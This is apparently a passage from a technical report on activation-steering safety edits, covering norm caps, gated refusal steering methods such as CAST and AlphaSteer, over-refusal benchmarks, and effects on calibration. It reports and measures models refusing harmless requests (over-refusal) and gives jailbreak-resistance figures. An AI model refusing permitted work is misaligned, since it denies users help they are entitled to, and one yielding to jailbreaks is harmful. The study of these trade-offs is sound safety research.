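Their explanation is that a strongly steered vector of fixed length has less room for everything else. The same thing happens in the worked example, where the length guard reduced the third entry from 3 to 1.3 even though steering had not changed it. Judging by the first column of the table, a norm cap that shortened strongly steered activations would probably do more harm than good. But length has a large effect only where steering has already ruined the text. At a similarity of 0.1, where perplexity rises by only about 10%, a developer can largely ignore length.

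Keeping the length fixed does not guarantee fluent text either. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that preserve length, at the same average cosine similarity. One adds a fixed vector and rescales the result, while the other rotates every activation by a fixed angle towards the concept. At high strengths, the rotation produced much higher perplexity and less stable task scores.

The methods differ in how much they turn each token's activation. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but one of length 40 by only 14 degrees. A fixed rotation turns both equally. If the edit includes the first token, whose activation is enormous, a fixed addition would hardly turn it, but a rotation would turn it as far as any other. Turning it that far could explain part of the damage, since some models depend heavily on that token. Nguyen and colleagues,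 who also restore the original length, aim for less alignment with the steering direction when a token's activation is nearly perpendicular to it, so that unrelated tokens are not turned far.

Rescaling activations to their original length after a fixed addition made little difference to perplexity or task scores. One reason may be normalisation, which gives the next sublayer the same input with or without rescaling. Rescaling mattered more when the method steered each token to the same cosine similarity. At high strengths, letting the length grow gave lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than restoring it, although the MMLU test had only 300 questions. These results suggest that restoring the length helps slightly at best when steering is moderate and can do harm when steering is strong.

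### Guards on a steered activation

Eshraghi and colleagues combined a length guard with a clamp guard, which keeps the projection of the steered activation between 0 and 40. They also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used.

Turning on all three reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 on part of a toxicity test with Gemma 2 2B, and cut repeated phrases by about two-thirds. The ablation switched them on and off together, so the effect of each one is unknown. The repetition penalty probably explains much of the fall in repetition, but it is less likely to have caused the fall in perplexity, since repetitive text is easy to predict and usually has low perplexity. The clamp guard may have contributed most, since rescaling alone changed little in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments.

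Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the guards improved fluency without weakening the steering, because they applied the same steering in both conditions. But a clamp guard can cancel much of what steering adds. The steering strength for this model and task was 35, so if reducing toxicity meant subtracting 35 × v, any token whose projection started between 0 and 35 would end at exactly 0. The guard would then have turned soft steering into projection-out, a much smaller change for most tokens. Comparing toxicity with and without the guards would show whether they improved fluency by weakening the intended effect.

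### Norm caps as a safety measure

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested a norm cap on the whole activation as a safety measure in a language model. The indirect evidence suggests that a carefully set cap would do little harm to ordinary performance but probably wouldn't make the model much safer.

A cap on activation length should do little harm in ordinary use because the activations of generated tokens are fairly steady in length. In the five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, the standard deviation was 11% to 16% of the mean. If lengths follow a normal distribution, a cap two standard deviations above the mean would shorten the activations of 2.3% of generated tokens, by an average of less than 6% of the mean length. For prompt tokens, the standard deviation was 140% to 479% of the mean, largely because of the first few positions,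 so a developer should set the cap using generated tokens and exempt the start of the prompt.

The benefit of a norm cap is doubtful because the cap limits an activation's length without changing its direction. It would reduce harm only if harmful answers came with unusually long activations, and we found no evidence that they do. A cap seems more useful as protection against another edit that has gone wrong.

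The closest safety method we found limits the size of a layer's update instead. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies what one layer adds to the residual stream by a factor between −1 and 1, which falls when the model's attention becomes more spread out than it was while reading the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average share of jailbreaks that failed from 38.1% to 97.0%. In a test of general instruction following, a judge preferred the edited model's answers to the unedited model's 50.5% of the time, so there was no sign of a loss in quality.

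But limiting the size of the update does not explain the result. When Dang and colleagues removed the negative factors, so that the method could shrink the update but not reverse it, the share of failed jailbreaks fell to 41.7%, barely above the unedited model's. Reversal is also a large edit, because a factor of −1 keeps the update the same length but moves the layer's output by twice that length.

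## Over-refusal, and gates that decide when to intervene

Many safety edits work by making a model refuse more often, so their most direct side effect is over-refusal. A gate tries to avoid this by applying the edit only to requests that look harmful. Gated edits have caused far fewer mistaken refusals than the same kind of edit applied to every request. But harmless requests still get the full edit when the gate misclassifies them, and standard tests can easily miss these cases.

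### What counts as over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful answer when a safe and plausible one is possible. In some cases a model clearly should answer, such as when someone asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, or a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Dual-use chemistry is harder. A model over-refuses if it won't say which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, since that information is on warning labels. It should refuse a user who asks how to produce as much of the gas as possible. A student's question about why the reaction happens falls somewhere in between, but the model can answer it safely by explaining the principle and the danger without giving a procedure.

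A model can also refuse by offering only alternatives, such as suggesting ways to decorate a piñata when asked how to smash one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts such an answer as a full refusal. A partial refusal mixes refusing and helping, as when a model warns that killing time is unsafe and then lists things to do at an airport. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. An edit that makes answers vague could therefore leave the refusal rate unchanged.

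### Three test sets

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, all short English questions that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand. They cover ten types, with 25 prompts each, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, definitions and historical events. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, which are slightly altered versions of the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Results on the unsafe prompts show whether a model scores well on the safe ones just by answering everything.

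OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Cui and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five safe ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more safe ones too (rank correlation 0.89).

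Some of the "safe" prompts are probably harmful. In a check against expert labels, the voting models passed 96% of safe prompts but also 16% of harmful ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed would be too. Out of 80,000 prompts, that is about 1,400, more than the whole hard subset. Harmful prompts could be much more common in that subset, since it collects the prompts that models refuse most. If an edit increases refusals there, some of the added refusals may be correct.

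An and colleagues automatically generated PHTest, a test of false refusals, and tailored its prompts to the model under test. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that it has 3,260 prompts. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) gives "how to kill a mosquito" as an example and reports that many defences raised the false-refusal rate on PHTest.

### How the judge changes the score

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on who or what judges the answers. Röttger and colleagues compared human labels with a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and with GPT-4 as a judge. These are the shares of safe prompts that each method marked as full or partial refusals:

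| Model | Human labels | Phrase search | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |

The phrase search undercounted refusals for the first three models and overcounted them for GPT-4, where it flagged an answer that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. An activation edit that makes a model apologize more could therefore raise the measured refusal rate without making the model refuse more often.

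A judge model can also refuse to classify an answer, as GPT-4 did with 11 of the most harmful ones. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) raises the same concern about harmless prompts that look harmful, so it uses a phrase search and then has people review the answers.

### What zero new refusals shows

Suppose an edited model refuses none of the XSTest prompts that the unedited model answered, and that the unedited model answered all 250. If the edit causes new refusals at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

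p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%,

so a perfect result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. On a million similar requests a day, that would be 12,000 new refusals. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no new refusals, which is roughly the size of PHTest.

Even this assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. XSTest's prompts are not, and Röttger and colleagues say that the test can reveal a weakness but can't establish a general strength. It has also become easy. Cui and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts properly.

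### Reducing over-refusal can weaken safety

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether edits that reduce over-refusal change only what they should. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated skills. Control specificity means preserving closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means preserving that refusal even under adversarial prompts designed to bypass it.

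Goyal and Daumé compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector: a difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, a vector trained to make helpful answers more likely, or one produced by combining probing with such training. The fifth is Wang and colleagues' partial orthogonalisation, which already has a safeguard for true refusals. To give the other four a similar safeguard, Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behaviour.

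The table gives each unedited score, followed by the range of changes in percentage points across the five methods. The last two columns show how often a safety classifier rated answers to harmful requests as safe.

| Model | PHTest prompts answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe answers, plain requests | Safe answers, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 55% (−8 to +3) | 45% (+2 to +6) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
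| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 62% (−29 to −1) | 19% (−17 to −1) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% (+16 to +32) | 49% (−8 to +2) | 31% (+1 to +7) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 29% (−1 to 0) | 0% (no change) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

Over-refusal on PHTest fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, as did resistance to adversarial prompts. The 2,500 adversarial tests pair 25 attack prompts with 100 harmful requests, so they carry less information than 2,500 independent tests would. Still, a drop in every combination is hard to attribute to chance. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to lose the most resistance.

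General skills mostly held up. Apart from the trained vector's severe damage to Qwen, Goyal and Daumé found no significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K. With 500 questions per test, that does not rule out moderate losses. For example, the difference of means lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Gemma's GSM8K score is uninformative because the unedited model failed the formatting rules and scored zero.

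Surprisingly, the results were similar without the safeguards. Goyal and Daumé attribute this to adversarial prompts giving harmful requests activations much like those of harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. This overlap is also a problem for gates, which have to use the same activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

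### CAST: a similarity threshold

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gate known as CAST. It uses one direction to detect harmful requests and another to cause refusals:

1. Average the activations over all tokens of each harmful and harmless example prompt. The main axis along which these averages vary is the condition vector.
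2. For a new prompt, measure the cosine similarity between its activation and the activation's projection onto the condition vector.
3. Compare the result with a threshold. A search over the example prompts chooses the threshold, the layer, and whether the gate opens above or below the threshold.
4. If the gate opens, add the refusal vector at the chosen layers for the rest of the answer. Otherwise, change nothing.

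In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8B model, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%. In Qwen 1.5, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 2.2%. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to build the gate, so the test contained few of the requests a gate is most likely to misclassify.

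Other researchers later found much larger losses in ordinary use. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, reported that three models with CAST solved no problems in two maths tests. Without CAST, the same models solved 79% to 96% of the problems in one of those tests, GSM8K. The researchers concluded that the gate misclassified maths problems as harmful requests. An over-refusal test alone would not have revealed this failure, because the models with CAST still answered 76% to 94% of XSTest's safe prompts, at most 6 percentage points fewer than without it.

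The way the gate opens may help explain this. In Hermes 2 Pro, the search set the gate to open when the similarity was *below* 0.048. Such a gate can open on any prompt that lacks a particular pattern, which might include a maths problem that resembles neither set of examples. Lee and colleagues' search also maximised a score on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a mixture very unlike ordinary use.

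### SCANS: an edit in one direction or the other

*SCANS*, by Cao, Yang and Zhao, aims to reduce over-refusal while preserving refusals of harmful requests. The method, which Wang and colleagues call SCAN, appends a positive word such as "Sure" to the request and records how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the added word. It then compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, SCANS subtracts a refusal vector in the middle layers; otherwise, it adds the vector.

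SCANS therefore edits the activations on every request, including harmless ones, because g in the earlier formula for gated addition is always −1 or 1. With SCANS, Llama 2 7B refused 9.2% of safe XSTest prompts, down from 58.0%, and 93.5% of unsafe ones, down from 100%. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 47.2% to 40.5%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.8 to 9.3. Llama 2 13B lost only 0.6 points on MMLU.

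The results for different thresholds in Llama 2 7B show how sensitive a gate can be:

| Threshold | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 raises correct refusals by 6 points and mistaken refusals by 24 points. Cao and colleagues say they chose 0.75 because of these results, so the figures at that setting are probably somewhat better than they would be on new prompts.

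### FGAS: reading the feed-forward output

Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, argue that the residual stream is a poor place to look for harmful intent because it mixes information from every earlier layer and token. Their gate, FGAS, reads the output of a single feed-forward sublayer before it joins the stream:

1. Average the sublayer's output over all tokens of the request.
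2. Keep only the components along the main axes of variation in a set of harmful and harmless examples.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the result to the average harmful example and to the average harmless one.
4. If the first similarity exceeds the second by a set margin, add the refusal vector. Otherwise, change nothing.

They compared FGAS with CAST and SCANS on five types of adversarial attack and four tests of ordinary use. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to general instructions over a reference model's.

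| Model and method | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval wins | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unedited | 66.4% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| CAST | 97.6% | 78.8% | 64.5% | 66.7% | 89.0% |
| SCANS | 67.6% | 69.6% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| FGAS | 97.8% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, unedited | 44.0% | 97.2% | 90.5% | 59.1% | 84.7% |
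| CAST | 98.6% | 95.6% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| SCANS | 80.6% | 78.4% | 84.0% | 59.1% | 84.7% |
| FGAS | 97.4% | 96.4% | 86.0% | 58.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, unedited | 44.0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| CAST | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| SCANS | 59.6% | 42.0% | 91.0% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| FGAS | 98.0% | 94.0% | 91.0% | 73.2% | 91.3% |

FGAS has the best overall balance in all three models. The gate's position seems to matter, since results in Qwen3 got worse when Luo, Wei and Zhao had the gate read the residual stream instead. The comparison with SCANS is less certain because its MMLU and GSM8K scores are identical to the unedited model's in all three cases, which is odd for a method that edits every request. Luo, Wei and Zhao's version of SCANS may not have edited requests it classified as harmless.

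The AlpacaEval column also gives a minimum for how often the FGAS gate opens by mistake. The models always picked their most likely token, so a closed gate leaves an answer unchanged. The win rate fell by 4 to 4.5 points in each model, so unless the judge was inconsistent, the gate must have opened on at least that share of ordinary instructions.

### AlphaSteer: an edit that should vanish on harmless prompts

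AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for harmless activations and equal to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They collect harmless activations as the columns of a matrix H and find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalues close to zero. Harmless activations have almost no component along these directions. A projection P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along them. They set Δ = MP, so ΔH ≈ 0 whatever M is. They then fit M by regression so that MPh is close to r when h comes from a harmful prompt.

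Suppose activations have three entries, and the third is always zero in harmless ones. P then keeps only the third entry, so a harmless activation of (2, 6, 0) gets no edit. If a harmful activation of (2, 6, 3) gets the full refusal vector, an activation of (2, 6, 1) gets a third of it.

When there are many harmless examples, their activations have at least a small component in practically every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. The edit then slightly changes the activations on those examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover new kinds of harmless prompts, which may have large components in directions where the examples had almost none.

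In their own tests the method did very well:

| Model | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 91.9% | 92.4% → 91.2% | 45% → 46% | 81% → 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% → 97.3% | 97.2% → 95.6% | 67% → 65% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% → 98.2% | 82.0% → 79.2% | 44% → 43% | 79% → 79% |

Adding the same refusal vector on every prompt blocked at least 99% of attacks on average, but Llama then answered only 4% of safe XSTest prompts and Gemma only 6%. Making the edit depend on the activation prevented most of this over-refusal.

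In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) warn that AlphaSteer may overfit when examples are scarce, because Δ has about 17 million entries when activations have 4,096. Their alternative for reducing toxic text is a simple classifier with one weight per activation entry. It gives each token a value between 0 and 1 and scales the edit by that value, so a borderline token gets a partial edit. But the value never reaches exactly zero, so every harmless token changes slightly.

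### An independent test near the boundary

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested gates on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another language model wrote ten harmless neighbours for each prompt, five with the same structure but harmless content and five that reused the harmful words in a harmless context. The table shows the share of neighbours that each model answered and the change in MMLU accuracy in points. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the edit according to how harmful the prompt seems.

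| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.6% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 66.8% (−20.8) | 63.2% (−21.6) | 47.8% (−6.2) | 28.4% (−17.2) |
| CAST | 82.4% (−3.4) | 91.4% (−1.2) | 70.8% (−0.1) | 76.8% (−0.5) |
| AdaSteer | 84.4% (−2.5) | 96.0% (−11.9) | 65.3% (−5.8) | 86.7% (−4.0) |
| AlphaSteer | 94.2% (−4.9) | 95.8% (−10.3) | 73.8% (−2.5) | 94.8% (−10.2) |

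MMLU accuracy and refusals of harmless neighbours need to be measured separately. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, but made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours it had previously answered. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral's score by 10 points on MMLU but only about 3 points on the neighbours.

AlphaSteer's result in Llama is the most striking, because Sheng and colleagues found a loss of only about one point on XSTest in the same model. Most of the mistaken refusals were of prompts that shared the harmful prompt's structure, not its vocabulary. Luo, Wei and Zhao argue that AlphaSteer relies on known patterns of attack. If so, the matrix may have learned the form of attacks as well as the content of their requests.

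The refusal counts are fairly reliable. The automatic judge matched human judgments on 92.6% of 202 answers and missed more refusals than it falsely flagged, so the true over-refusal rates may be slightly higher. But Canesse and colleagues chose requests near the boundary, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

### A gate moves the cost into its false positives

A gate's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which it opens. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate opens on every harmful request and on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it opens on all 100 harmful ones and on 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so it intervenes on about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

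In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that open the gate, and f the false-positive rate, then

harmless requests edited per harmful request edited = f(1 − b) / (t × b).

The same gate would look excellent on a test set that is half harmful, because 99% of its edits would go to harmful requests. At a false-positive rate of 4%, about what the AlpacaEval results suggest for FGAS, the gate would edit 40 harmless requests for every harmful one in ordinary use. To edit no more harmless requests than harmful ones, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which XSTest is too small to establish.

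The gate in the example is still a big improvement on editing all 99,900 harmless requests, but when it opens by mistake, a stronger edit makes a refusal more likely. Luo, Wei and Zhao suggest that an accurate gate lets a developer use a stronger edit without worrying about harmless requests, which is true only for requests where the gate stays closed.

The mistakes will also tend to fall on the same people. Suppose 1% of harmless requests concern subjects such as toxicology, and the gate opens on half of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is still about 1%, and most users would hardly notice the gate, but it would open on about half of a toxicologist's questions about their work.

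A developer can measure part of this harm by counting how often the gate opens on ordinary traffic, without generating or judging any answers. If it opens on 1.1% of requests and at most 0.1% of all requests are harmful, the false-positive rate is at least 1%. Reading a sample of the requests that opened it would show which users the false positives affect.

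## Calibration

A count of correct answers won't show whether a safety edit has worsened a model's calibration on ordinary requests. This matters because people use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. If the edit makes the model more confident but no more accurate, they will check less often even though they need to check just as much.

Confidence comes in two forms. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the model's output probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". Software that passes doubtful answers to a human reviewer can use either, but a person in a chat sees only stated confidence.

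A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities agree only loosely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 between them in four models. Which one is better calibrated depends on the task. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) found token probabilities more reliable on multiple-choice questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found stated confidence far better calibrated on difficult maths problems. An edit could damage one without the other, so a developer should test both.

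### ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

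Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy and gives 80% confidence for every answer. After an edit, its accuracy falls to 78% and its stated confidence rises to 95%. An accuracy benchmark shows a 2-point drop, while expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.17. A user who trusted the stated confidence would expect 50 wrong answers and get 220.

The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.20. When a model with accuracy a states the same confidence c every time, its score is

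Brier = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first part is the calibration gap. The second remains even when that gap is zero, because a constant confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The unedited model in the example has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. An edit that sets every confidence to one sensible value would therefore score well on ECE, and a developer would need the Brier score to notice the problem.

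ECE is also noisy in small tests. If 1,000 answers are spread evenly over the confidence range, a perfectly calibrated model will score about 0.03 by chance with ten bins and about 0.05 with 25. *TypedBench* (2026) therefore reports each ECE alongside its "null ECE", the average score of a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. Nikas and colleagues use a smoothed ECE that does not require choosing bins.

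### A hard and a soft edit compared

The best comparison of a hard edit with a soft one comes from *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026). The models answered a factual question and then, in a separate step, rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues identified ten components, mostly feed-forward sublayers, that contributed most to inflated ratings, and edited the components' output at the last token before the rating.

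The hard edit, mean ablation, replaces each component's output with a fixed average. The average comes from prompts where the researchers had swapped the model's wrong answer for the correct one, which usually lowered its confidence. In this report's terms, this clamps a whole vector instead of one projection. The soft edit subtracts a multiple of the difference between the component's average output with the wrong answer and with the correct one.

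The table gives ECE with ten bins. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of factual questions without answer options.

| Model and test | Unedited | Mean ablation | Steering, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
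| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.155 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.109 |

Steering had a lower ECE than ablation in seven of the eight cases and nearly tied in the other. It had an unfair advantage, because Zhao and colleagues picked the best of several strengths on the same questions, while ablation had only one setting. But this doesn't explain the gap, because steering at a fixed strength of 0.5 still had the lower ECE in the same seven cases.

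Too much steering also worsened calibration. In the smaller Qwen model, ECE on PopQA fell to 0.111 at a strength of 0.5, then rose to 0.170 at 0.8. At a strength of 1, steering would move the average output on the examples used to build it to exactly the value that ablation imposes, but ablation, unlike steering, also erases all variation between questions. Projection-out around the benign mean has the same drawback, though it erases less.

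The near tie in Llama also looks different on the Brier score, where lower is better. On PopQA, mean ablation scored 0.161, while steering at 0.5 scored 0.146 despite its higher ECE of 0.063. Ablation seems to have matched average confidence to average accuracy but made confidence less useful for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

Even steering mostly lowered confidence on all questions. The smaller Qwen model's average stated confidence on PopQA was 66%, which together with an ECE of 0.492 implies an accuracy of about 17%. A model that always gave 17% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.130 for the best steering result.

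These edits targeted overconfidence and acted only after the model had answered, so they could not affect accuracy. The experiment shows that a hard edit can be a cruder way to change confidence than a soft one, but not how much a safety edit would disturb confidence by accident.

A developer can also repair calibration without editing activations. Platt scaling uses answers marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence into a probability of being right. It had a lower ECE than both edits in all four cases where Zhao and colleagues compared them. Refitting such a curve after a safety edit would correct the numbers that software uses, but it would not change a confidence level written in the model's text, such as "95%".

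### Why confidence can move while accuracy holds

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option scores highest, and an edit can change the size of that option's lead without changing the order. Normalisation is one way this can happen, because most models normalise the activation once more before they compute the score for each token. Projecting v out of the earlier example, h = (2, 6, 3), shortens it from 7 to about 3.6, so normalisation makes the remainder 1.94 times as large as it would have been without the edit.

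If the scores of two options depend only on that remainder, the gap between them also grows by a factor of 1.94. An option's probability would then rise from 70% to 84%, and every answer would stay the same. The effect would usually be much smaller, because a single direction rarely accounts for so much of the activation. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, the factor is only 1.05. Adding a large vector shrinks the rest of the activation and lowers the model's confidence.

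Stated confidence can also change because models seem to represent it largely separately from correctness. Miao and Ungar trained one linear probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would get a question right and another to predict the confidence it would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 at every layer. An edit that happened to lie partly along the confidence direction could therefore change the model's stated confidence with little direct effect on its answers.

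Their steering results allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector a quarter as long as a typical activation along the confidence direction raised average stated confidence on MMLU from 48.5% to 65.6%. A safety edit half as long as a typical activation, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to that direction, would move the activation along the direction by a tenth of the typical length. If the effect is proportional, that would raise stated confidence by about 7 percentage points.

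Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation. Replacing a model's wrong answer with the correct one reduced the model's preference for high ratings, but substituting another plausible wrong answer reduced it almost as much. The components they identified seem to respond to whether the model produced the answer and hardly at all to whether the answer is correct.

However, when Miao and Ungar's models rated their confidence and solved the problem in the same response, steering confidence more strongly also lowered accuracy. An accuracy benchmark would detect some of the damage in that case.

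### Evidence on side effects

We found no study that measures expected calibration error before and after a safety cap, clamp or projection-out. Some studies of safety edits use measures that could partly substitute for it. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), for example, reports accuracy and perplexity after every edit. Perplexity might reveal severe distortion of token probabilities but can't show a change in stated confidence.

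Evidence from other kinds of edit is mixed. Nikas and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B along 20 random directions and found that calibration barely changed. Their direction for ambiguity, which they hoped would improve calibration, did not consistently outperform the random ones. This is only mildly reassuring about safety edits, because random directions are a weak control here too. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with a confidence direction. A direction for sentiment also had little effect, which is better evidence because that direction has a meaning.

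Removing single SAE features also barely changed calibration. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, removed 300 features one at a time, and ECE changed by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. But removing one feature is a much smaller edit than O'Brien and colleagues' refusal clamps, so these results provide little evidence about how those clamps affect calibration.

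The same paper also tested a form of soft steering that adds vectors to attention heads to make a model more truthful, and the results are more worrying. In Mistral 7B, accuracy on a reading test was 61.4% with both ordinary prompting and steering, but ECE rose from 0.032 with ordinary prompting to 0.120 with steering. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 61.9% with both, and ECE rose from 0.086 to 0.260.

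If steering caused these differences, it tripled the calibration error without reducing accuracy. I would not rely much on them, though. The Brier score on the reading test was better with steering, which is hard to reconcile with worse calibration unless the steered model also got much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two runs may have differed in more than the steering. On MMLU, ECE was slightly lower with steering.

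### Confidence and the decision to answer

Confidence also affects whether a model answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave 500 multiple-choice questions to Gemma 3 27B, with an extra option to abstain. They built a steering vector by contrasting questions on which the model was very sure with questions on which it was less sure, and added it at one layer. At full strength, the vector was only about 6% as long as a typical activation.

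| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | not given here |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Accuracy on answered questions differed by less than 6 points between the strongest steering towards low confidence and the strongest towards high confidence. But wrong answers rose from about 14 to about 43 per 100 questions asked, because the model abstained less often when steered towards high confidence. An edit that raises confidence can therefore triple the errors users see with little change in an accuracy score that ignores abstentions.

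A safety edit could directly change when a model declines to answer, because refusing a harmful request and declining for lack of knowledge overlap inside the model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built separate directions for harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions about things that do not exist. Steering along one direction also affected abstention in the other two cases. Strengthening refusal might therefore make a model decline ordinary questions it could answer, and weakening it might make the model guess when it does not know.

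*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering three models during fine-tuning to prevent hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points, while MMLU scores stayed essentially unchanged.

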